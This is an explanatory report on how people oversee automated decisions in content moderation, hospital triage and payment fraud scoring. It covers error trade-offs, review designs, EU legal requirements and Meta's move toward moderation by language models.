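# Human oversight of AI in content moderation, healthcare and finance

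## How people review automated decisions

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop an automated system's decisions. Social media platforms, hospitals, insurers and banks all have such arrangements because they use software to sort large volumes of posts, scans, claims or payments. Depending on the field, the software either decides a case alone or prepares it for a staff member. Anyone who checks the result is a reviewer, whether their job title is content moderator, radiologist, claims doctor or fraud analyst.

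Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. Healthcare analytics here means software that analyzes scans, scores a patient's risk of getting worse, or helps an insurer decide whether to pay for care. Financial analytics means software that scores payments for fraud and applicants for credit. All three work in much the same way. A model gives an item a score, a rule written beforehand turns the score into an action, and a person may step in before the action, while the system runs, or afterwards.

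### A post, a patient and a payment

Automated systems examine videos uploaded to TikTok before they appear, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. Many such systems are classifiers, models that assign an item to a category or give it a score. TikTok has also begun to use large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can read a rule and a case and write a judgment. If the systems find nothing, the video appears without human review. If they find a violation with high confidence, they remove the video, also without human review; TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut cases such as nudity. The remaining videos go to a moderator, who removes them or lets them appear.

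TikTok may send a video that gathers many views to moderators for another review. Users can also report videos, and if a video's maker appeals its removal, a moderator decides the appeal. Software still makes most removals. IT-Online reported in July 2026 that TikTok took down about 184 million videos in the first quarter of the year, about 178 million of them through automated detection.

According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses an AI model to estimate whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a reviewer. The people who configured the enforcement system have in effect decided in advance how sure the model must be before the system deletes a post.

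Meta ranks posts that need human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), posts that depend on context, such as possible bullying, go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to specialists. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it plans to let newer AI systems make the first decision wherever they consistently beat its existing methods in tests. People would still write the rules, test the models and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

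In a hospital, the person usually stays closer to the decision. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) starts from the conventional "first-in, first-out" workflow, in which radiologists read scans in the order they arrive. AI changes that order through triage, which means ranking items so that reviewers see the most urgent or most likely cases first. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (2026) describes software that scans each image before the radiologist does and gives priority to suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the skull or a clot in the lung. The radiologist still reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, but the software's ranking determines which patients wait. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) treats as an open question what to do about scans that show disease but that the algorithm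 has moved down the list.

Some hospitals use risk scores to monitor inpatients. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024) describes one such tool, the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, at two hospitals. Nurses enter the patient's breathing rate, oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness, or the bedside monitor sends them. The software converts a single set of readings into a score from 0 to 8 or more. A protocol sets the response for each score level, from more frequent observation at the lower scores to an immediate call for the medical emergency team. At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, according to *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (2021), the system calls the team automatically, so nobody on the ward has to decide to call.

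Card payments leave the least time for review. While the customer waits at the till, a model scores the payment for likely fraud, and the bank's software compares the score with a threshold, the score above which a system flags an item or acts on it. The payment goes through if it scores below the threshold; otherwise the bank may refuse or hold it. Practice then varies. A fraud analyst may look through the account's history and release the money or block the card, or the bank may message the cardholder to ask them to confirm the payment. In the second case, the customer is the first person to review the flag, and they know whether they made the purchase but nothing about the score.

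### False alarms, misses and the base rate

An automated system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an item it flags or acts on but should have left alone, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but didn't. Which is worse depends on the setting. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a bank that flags a legitimate payment inconveniences a customer, while a patient may die if a hospital misses her breast cancer.

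Three measures describe how often these errors happen. Recall is the share of actual violations, tumours or frauds that the system flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is how common such cases are among all items, and people reading performance figures tend to forget it.

Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and that 0.3% of them, or 3,000, break its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Those sound like good numbers. The classifier flags 2,700 of the 3,000 violations and misses 300. But 1% of the 997,000 harmless posts is 9,970, so it flags 12,670 posts in all, and only 2,700 of them are violations. Recall is 90%. Precision is about 21%, which means that roughly four flags in five are wrong. In general:

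precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

Here that gives 0.0027 ÷ (0.0027 + 0.00997), or 0.213. The numbers are invented, though a base rate well under 1% is not far-fetched: TikTok's 184 million removals came to about 0.5% of uploads, according to IT-Online. (That is a removal rate. Nobody outside the company can read off it how many videos really broke the rules.)

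When 10% of the posts in a batch are violations, the same classifier's precision rises to 91%. So a precision figure measured in one place is of little use to a buyer in another place where the problem is rarer. The same applies to hospital alarms, since most patients on an ordinary ward are not about to collapse. This probably explains part of the trouble with NEWS2, the vital-signs score used across NHS England, which produces many false positives according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026).

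Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides the problem. The classifier above correctly classifies 98.97% of the million posts, but a system that flagged nothing would correctly classify 99.7% of them. The accuracy and error rates that platforms publish for automated moderation can hide the same problem. The European Commission explains that platforms have to publish these rates under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

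A platform can change its mix of errors by moving the threshold. The middle row below repeats the previous example, and the other two rows use made-up but plausible rates for the same classifier at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | All flags | Precision | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,910 (97%) | 39,880 (4%) | 42,790 | 7% | 90 |
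| Middle | 2,700 (90%) | 9,970 (1%) | 12,670 | 21% | 300 |
| High | 2,100 (70%) | 997 (0.1%) | 3,097 | 68% | 900 |

Raising the threshold spares more harmless posts but lets more violations through, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier or more information about each post.

Platforms can ease the trade-off by using two thresholds. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove a post when it is nearly certain and queues the post for human review when it is less certain. In the table's example, suppose software removes posts above the high threshold and people review those between the middle and high thresholds. The software then removes 3,097 posts, 997 of them harmless. Reviewers receive the other 9,573 flagged posts, of which only 600, about 6%, are violations, because the software has already removed the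 obvious ones. The remaining 300 violations are among the 987,330 unflagged posts.

### When the person acts

Policy documents usually classify oversight by how close the person is to the decision. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* uses the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. As datacraft's *Human oversight* paraphrases them, a person in the loop can intervene in every decision, a person on the loop intervenes during design and monitors the running system, and a person in command decides when and how to use the system at all. When setting up a review, it is more useful to know when the person will review the decision, because this determines which errors they can catch.

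In the strictest form of review, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, as the moderator does with a held video and the analyst does with a held payment. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because the person can still prevent the harm. However, reviewers can only correct the cases sent to them. In the two-threshold example, they can approve the 8,973 harmless posts in their queue, but they cannot restore the 997 that the software removed alone or take down the 300 violations it missed. A radiologist avoids this limit only by reading every scan.

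Approval also depends on the reviewer judging the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Reviewers with this bias tend to approve the errors they are supposed to stop. EDPS argues that when reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has become equivalent to an automated one. Shortage of time makes the bias worse, a concern the US Food and Drug Administration raises in its 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, according to JD Supra's legal summary *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. Experiments have also measured automation bias in clinicians.

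Monitoring is a looser form of oversight in which the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes stepping in as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output, and also includes the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Monitoring is suited to catching sudden surges of errors. If a software update makes a classifier remove ten times as many posts about an election as it did the day before, a person watching the totals can notice the increase and switch the classifier off. Errors that occur at a steady rate are harder to notice, because a constant 997 wrongful removals per million posts would not stand out on a chart of daily totals. People also become less vigilant when they watch a system that rarely fails.

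In an appeal, the person affected by a decision starts the review. Reviewers can then find false positives that both software and staff missed, and learn facts that the first decision lacked, such as what a joke meant or where a cardholder was when a payment was made. Appeals depend on people knowing about the decision, understanding it and taking the trouble to object. They miss most false negatives. Someone who reported a post may contest the platform's choice to leave it up, but a patient whose tumour the software missed has no decision to contest.

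According to the European Commission, reviewers overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed under the Digital Services Act. People who appeal are not a random sample of those affected, so this reversal rate cannot be used as the error rate for all decisions. The same is true of reversal rates at outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, where users can dispute a platform's decision.

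In retrospective sampling, reviewers draw a subset of past decisions and judge them again. This is the only form of review that can search systematically for errors everyone missed. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling at a fixed rate, for example 10% of the logs, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Both are needed because a sample of only removed posts can reveal posts that were wrongly removed, but not posts that were wrongly left up. Sampling comes too late for people in the sample whose harm cannot be undone, and it does not directly help those outside it.

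Random sampling is also inefficient at finding rare violations. The 300 missed violations in the example lie among 987,330 unflagged posts, so a reviewer would have to read about 3,300 randomly chosen posts, on average, to find one. EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and reading mainly the posts that scored just under the threshold would find misses faster. But such a sample is no longer representative. To estimate how many violations the system misses overall, an analyst has to weight each post according to its chance of being sampled, and the sample must still include some of the lowest-scoring posts.

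## Why a person is kept in the decision

Reviewers cost money and slow decisions down, so an organization needs a reason to employ them. Some of the usual reasons concern accuracy, since a person may catch the software's errors. Others concern what an organization owes the people it makes decisions about, and these would still hold if the software made fewer errors than the reviewers. Where reviewers belong in the process depends on which of these reasons the organization has for employing them.

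### Errors that a person might catch

A classifier learns from past examples, and a written rule covers the situations its authors had in mind, so neither is much help with something new. In September 2016 Facebook deleted a Norwegian writer's post that contained Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook's rule against pictures of naked children made no exception for a famous war photograph. The company restored the picture after protests in Norway, where the prime minister had also posted it.

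Most people can see that the rule was not meant for this photograph, but a moderator told to apply it as written would probably have deleted the photograph too. Unforeseen cases are therefore a reason to have reviewers who may depart from a rule or pass the case to someone who can change the rule. These cases also have to reach the reviewers. A classifier can give a very high score to a post unlike anything in its training data, and the two-threshold system described earlier would then remove the post without review. Only an appeal or a random sample would reveal the mistake. LLMs ease the problem somewhat, because a platform can give an LLM a revised rule the same day instead of collecting new examples to retrain a classifier, but someone still has to notice that the rule needs revising.

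Sometimes the software applies a sound rule but lacks a relevant fact. A fraud model may have no data showing that the cardholder is on holiday, and a vital-signs score may not allow for a lung disease that keeps a patient's oxygen low all year. In a classic example from the 1950s by the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

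*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reviewed comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas. It reported that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. Context therefore helps only when the reviewer has a relevant fact that the model lacks. A doctor at the bedside often has one, but a moderator who sees a single clip for a few seconds, without the conversation around it, may have less information than a model given the whole thread. Even when the model lacks a fact, giving it to the software or asking the customer may be cheaper than having a person review the decision.

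In medicine, context can include more than missing data. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) separate four questions that a clinician has to answer: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means in these particular circumstances. Answering one well does not settle the others. A model might correctly predict that an operation would add six months to a patient's life, but the patient might still prefer to forgo it and spend the time at home. Even with better predictions, the clinician would still need to discuss that choice with the patient. The paper is conceptual, however, and offers no evidence that busy clinicians weigh all four questions when they check a machine's output.

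### Answering for a decision and contesting it

An organization can be held accountable for an AI system's decisions without having a person check each one. A bank can name an executive who answers for its credit model, and a hospital can compensate a patient whether a person or a model read the scan. This weakens the common argument that a person must be kept in the decision because a regulator cannot discipline a model and a court cannot make it pay damages. A reviewer adds to accountability only if she has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. Tambone and colleagues similarly argue that oversight of medical AI requires competence and independent judgment, which a clinician's presence does not guarantee.

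People affected by a decision also need a real chance to contest it, which means someone with the power to change it has to consider their objection. If a platform sends an appeal back to the same model with the same inputs, it will most likely get the same answer. A different model might do better than the first, and would certainly be quicker than a person, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a person must hear the appeal.

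The remaining argument is that fairness requires letting someone who loses an account, a loan or a treatment put their case to a person who can understand it. Some users would rather have a correct answer in a minute than a hearing next month. The practical case for human review is stronger when people bring facts that standard forms don't cover. The 30% reversal rate reported earlier for appeals under the Digital Services Act amounts to about 50 million changed decisions, but it doesn't show how many of those changes needed a person.

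### The judgments behind the model

Moderation software learns from posts that people have labelled, and its precision and recall measure how often it agrees with people. No test independent of human judgment can show whether a joke is harassment. Hospitals and banks have more independent evidence, such as a biopsy or a cardholder's report of a theft, but not for every decision. A bank that declines a payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent, and a lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

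Even a platform that automated every decision would therefore need some people to label posts, though far fewer than it needs to review them all. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a precision of about 90% to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence. The number of randomly chosen flagged posts to label is:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,460

The number of labels needed is almost the same whether the platform removes one million posts or a hundred million. It grows if the platform wants separate figures for each rule in each language. With 20 rules and 30 languages, there are 600 combinations, which would take about 2.1 million labels. The people who label the posts should also not see the model's verdict first, because if they tend to copy it, the platform is partly measuring the model against itself.

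### If the machine made fewer errors than people

Suppose that software decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. A reviewer checks every case. She catches half of the errors, but she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions. She has corrected 100 errors and added 196, so the total has risen from 200 to 296. If e is the software's error rate, review reduces the number of errors only when:

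wrongful override rate < catch rate × e ÷ (1 − e)

In this example the limit is 0.5 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 1%. If the software got 20% of cases wrong, the limit would be 12.5%. Reviewers of accurate software have to be very sparing with their overrides. (The calculation counts all errors as equal. A hospital that fears missed tumours much more than false alarms may reasonably accept a higher total.)

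As software improves, the case for checking every decision gets weaker, although reviewers can still help when they know something the software doesn't. The need for accountability, fair appeals and fresh human labels does not shrink in the same way. Meeting it requires managers who answer for the system, staff who decide appeals, and people who label samples, but no one has to approve each decision. Meta's plan for content enforcement, described earlier, keeps people in roughly these roles. When a choice depends on a patient's own wishes, however, the clinician has to be part of the decision itself.

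### When EU law requires a person

The EU has general rules on human review that cut across industries. Several US states have narrower ones, for instance on health insurers' denials.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organization may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes it. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

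The word "solely" gives organizations an incentive to add a token reviewer, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. It is less clear when content moderation comes under Article 22. Removing an account that a business depends on more plausibly qualifies than removing one comment.

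Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to let users complain about removals and suspensions, and about a refusal to act on a report. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The original moderation decision can be fully automated. The article does not define supervision, so it is unclear whether a qualified person has to read every complaint.

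### Which systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. Many medical devices meet this test, and Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk. Otherwise, the system's use must be listed in the Act's *Annex III*. The table applies both tests to the uses covered in this report.

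| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit-scoring entry excepts it | – |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A private health insurer's decision on a claim | Not named in the list | – |
| Eligibility for public healthcare services | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
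| Emergency patient triage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Moderation of posts on a platform | Not named in the list | – |

Annex III's list of high-risk systems is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the Commission can change it only by a formal legal act. The entry closest to moderation covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) treats that entry as particularly relevant to democracy because of its bearing on election integrity. But a classifier that deletes posts during a campaign to enforce the platform's rules does not have that purpose, at least on a plain reading. Annex III also lists systems for judging workers' performance,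 which would include software that monitors and evaluates moderators' work.

Large platforms are still partly subject to the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, makes the Commission responsible for supervising AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The Commission is to start from the risk assessments, safeguards and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The amendment does not add moderation to the AI Act's high-risk list.

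A provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, cannot avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's draft explains that a person's involvement does not change what a system is for. Systems that only do narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work or a few similar functions can be exempt, and the degree of human involvement may help to show that a system qualifies. A system that profiles people can never use these exemptions, which should rule them out for most credit scoring of individuals.

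The dates in the table are recent. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Guidance written before the summer may give the wrong deadline. Dennstädt and colleagues, for example, tell hospitals to prepare for August 2026. Many hospitals could probably use the extra time, since only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed in an EU study they cite felt ready for the Act.

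If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank could go on using a credit model from 2027 for years without those duties applying, although the GDPR still would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### What overseers must be able to do

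Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
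- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

This list does not require a person to approve each decision. The Act requires that only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a monitoring team that understands the credit model and can stop it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, hosts a detailed guideline on Article 14 for organizations that must apply it.

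Article 26 covers the deployer, the organization using the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's central duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that told nurses to watch an alarm but did not let them override it would fail the authority requirement. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months where they control them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system helps to make a decision about them.

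Article 26 does not set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. Deployers are free to organize their own resources, so "necessary support" could mean very different things in two hospitals with the same software. The Omnibus has also relaxed a related duty on training. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit parts of Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection, but the Omnibus does not extend that power to Article 26.

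### Objections to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the job assigned to them. Most of the experiments he reviews suggest that they can't. People often follow wrong advice and override good advice, and their decisions do not reliably improve when the software provides explanations.

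His second argument is that such a policy can do harm even though it looks like a safeguard. An agency that could not justify using an unreliable or unfair algorithm alone can justify it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The public then accepts a tool it might otherwise have rejected, but the official does not stop the errors. The economist Johannes Walter expressed the same worry in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He said that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

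Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adoption. His study concerns governments, and private banks and platforms have no comparable democratic procedure, but his demand for evidence is easy to apply to them too.

Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the person overseeing an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light misled operators about a valve that had stuck open. Another is Air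 France Flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public account of both accidents centred on human error. A claims doctor who signs hundreds of software-prepared denials a day could be blamed in the same way.

Defenders of the AI Act can partly answer Green. Under the GDPR, an organization can take a decision outside Article 22 by adding genuine human involvement, but under the AI Act a high-risk system remains high-risk even with a reviewer. Its provider must also meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain once those requirements are met. Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, at least on paper. It may still fail, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to show by experiment that reviewers catch errors. Article 26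 partly answers Elish, because a reviewer who is blamed can cite it if her employer denied her training or authority. It helps her less if she had the training and authority but only thirty seconds per case.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) suggest in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also handles automation bias awkwardly. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they find no explanation for this in the drafting history. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of the bias. But many of its causes lie in the workplace, where the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets and how long she has for each. Awareness is also hard to enforce, since an inspector can check that a warning was on the screen but not whether the reviewer had it in mind. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and propose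 that the technical standards for the Act draw on current research into how people work with AI.

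## How often automated and human moderators get it wrong

Whether a human reviewer reduces errors depends on how often the reviewer and the software are each wrong. Most of the available figures on content moderation come from the platforms, and they measure different things. A platform may publish the share of its removals that were mistaken or the share of appeals that succeeded, but neither figure measures how many violations stayed up.

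### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced the move to AI-led enforcement described earlier, and said it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), and the new systems use LLMs. Meta said software is better suited to repetitive review of graphic content, which can harm moderators' health, and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would keep a key role in reports to the police.

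To support the plan, Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Software has a natural advantage in some of this work. In one of Meta's examples, someone logs in to an account from a new place, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest a stolen account. Success at spotting such patterns is weak evidence about how the same systems handle a political joke.

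In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year (summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026). Half of review requests is much less than half of all moderation decisions, because Meta's software already decided many cases without human review.

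It is not entirely clear when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, but in December 2025 Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that it had recently been testing the models and would move to them over the next few years. A date between January and June 2026 seems more likely.

The Financial Times's sources said Meta mainly wants to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says the LLMs do better work than people, making 13% fewer mistakes and finding 10% more violations in its internal tests. One insider said the models still remove harmless posts or hide them from other users, and that Meta has too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

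More employees described problems to the Guardian in November, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They spoke of "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. They said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users then find it harder to get a mistake corrected, even if they know someone at the company. Meta replied with the same test results and pointed out that users can appeal.

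The employees' account is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show whether they happen more often than they did when people made the decisions. Meta's figures do compare people with software, but the company has published too little for anyone outside to check the comparison.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that Meta has not publicly described how it ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and that the results have not been independently verified. Meta has not released the test posts or said how serious the errors were. If the tests counted every error equally, a deleted holiday photograph would carry the same weight as a death threat left online.

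The 13% also depends on which reviewers Meta compared the software with, because a contractor who has a few seconds per post is easier to outperform than a specialist with time to look up the background. Meta says that before deployment it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If it counts any departure from those reviewers' decisions as a mistake, no model could score better than they do, so the 13% would be an improvement over ordinary reviewers.

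Then there is the average. Suppose that 80% of the test posts are in English and 20% in other languages, and that human reviewers get 10% wrong in both groups. The software gets 7.5% of the English posts wrong and 13.5% of the others. Its overall error rate is:

0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 13.5% = 8.7%

Suppose, hypothetically, that the overall error rate is 13% below the reviewers' 10%, although errors outside English have risen by 35%. In that case, Meta's average and its employees' complaints about other languages could both be accurate.

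A lower error rate can also go with a higher number of errors, because software is cheap and fast enough to decide more cases. Say that reviewers decide 1,000,000 cases and get 5% wrong, which makes 50,000 errors. Software with 13% fewer errors per decision has an error rate of 4.35%. If Meta uses it to decide 20% more cases, the total is:

1,200,000 × 4.35% = 52,200

So there would be about 4% more errors than before (0.87 × 1.20 = 1.044). Total errors rise if the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%. The 20% growth is an assumption, because Meta has not said how much its volume has grown. The extra errors might be worth accepting, since some of the additional decisions would remove violations that nobody had time to review before. But users need the total as well as the error rate to know whether wrongful removals are becoming more common.

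Software errors also tend to cluster, because a faulty model will probably repeat its mistake on every similar post until someone notices. When a tired moderator misreads a post, the next moderator may still read a similar one correctly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in the last quarter of 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. An average over the whole quarter would hide most of such a surge.

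### One removal in ten

The best public figures on Meta's errors are its estimates of the precision of its removals, meaning the share that were correct. Meta gave its first, rough estimate in January 2025 in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, which announced looser rules on speech. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in it that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. Meta began to publish measured figures later that year.

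| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (Kaplan's rough estimate for Meta) | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| July–September 2025 | over 90% | over 87% |
| End of June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The figures in the last row come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and cover the months in which LLMs were taking over review requests. Precision did not fall during those months, which is evidence against the idea that the change had severely damaged enforcement by the summer. However, the figures combine removals by people, older classifiers and LLMs, so they can't show which of the three improved. Precision also tends to rise when a platform leaves doubtful posts alone, and Meta credited part of its earlier progress to using automated systems in a more targeted way.

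The figure of one mistake in ten is a share of removals, and mistakes look much rarer as a share of all content. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, an entry on a news aggregator, puts the quarter's wrongful removals at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. All three figures can describe the same mistakes. Someone deciding whether to trust a removal needs the share of removals that were wrong, and someone staffing an appeals desk needs the daily count.

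Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company makes its estimates. People label a sample of the posts that Meta acted on as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third breaks ties. The measurement covers most enforcement actions, but not yet all. Meta says that the labellers also make mistakes, but that these typically don't affect the result.

Such mistakes could matter more than that suggests. Suppose true precision is 91% and a single labeller gets 5% of posts wrong in either direction. The measured figure would be:

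0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 86.9%

The estimate is about four points too low, because there are many more correct removals to mislabel than wrong ones. With a second labeller and a tiebreaker, whose mistakes are independent of the others', the labelling error falls to about 0.7% and the estimate rises to 90.4%. A platform that introduced the second procedure between two reports would seem to have improved its enforcement when it had only improved its measurement. (There is no evidence that this explains Instagram's rise.)

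Meta also publishes figures on prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. In March 2026, Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that later reports would reflect this. If the models used for measurement and enforcement miss the same kinds of violation, those violations will be absent from both the removals and the estimate of what remains.

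Prevalence is still the closest thing Meta publishes to a measure of the violations it misses. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. These percentages don't give recall, because they weight each violation by how often it is viewed. Outside researchers have to estimate misses by sampling posts themselves, as they have done for hate speech on Twitter.

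### Successful appeals

Nearly all the appeals behind the 30% reversal rate under the Digital Services Act probably concerned the platforms' own rules. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their terms and conditions.

Comparing platforms should become easier. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced that the first reports in a common format were due at the end of February 2026. The format includes accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation, broken down by language. But platforms still measure these themselves, and two companies may count errors differently even when they report the same metric.

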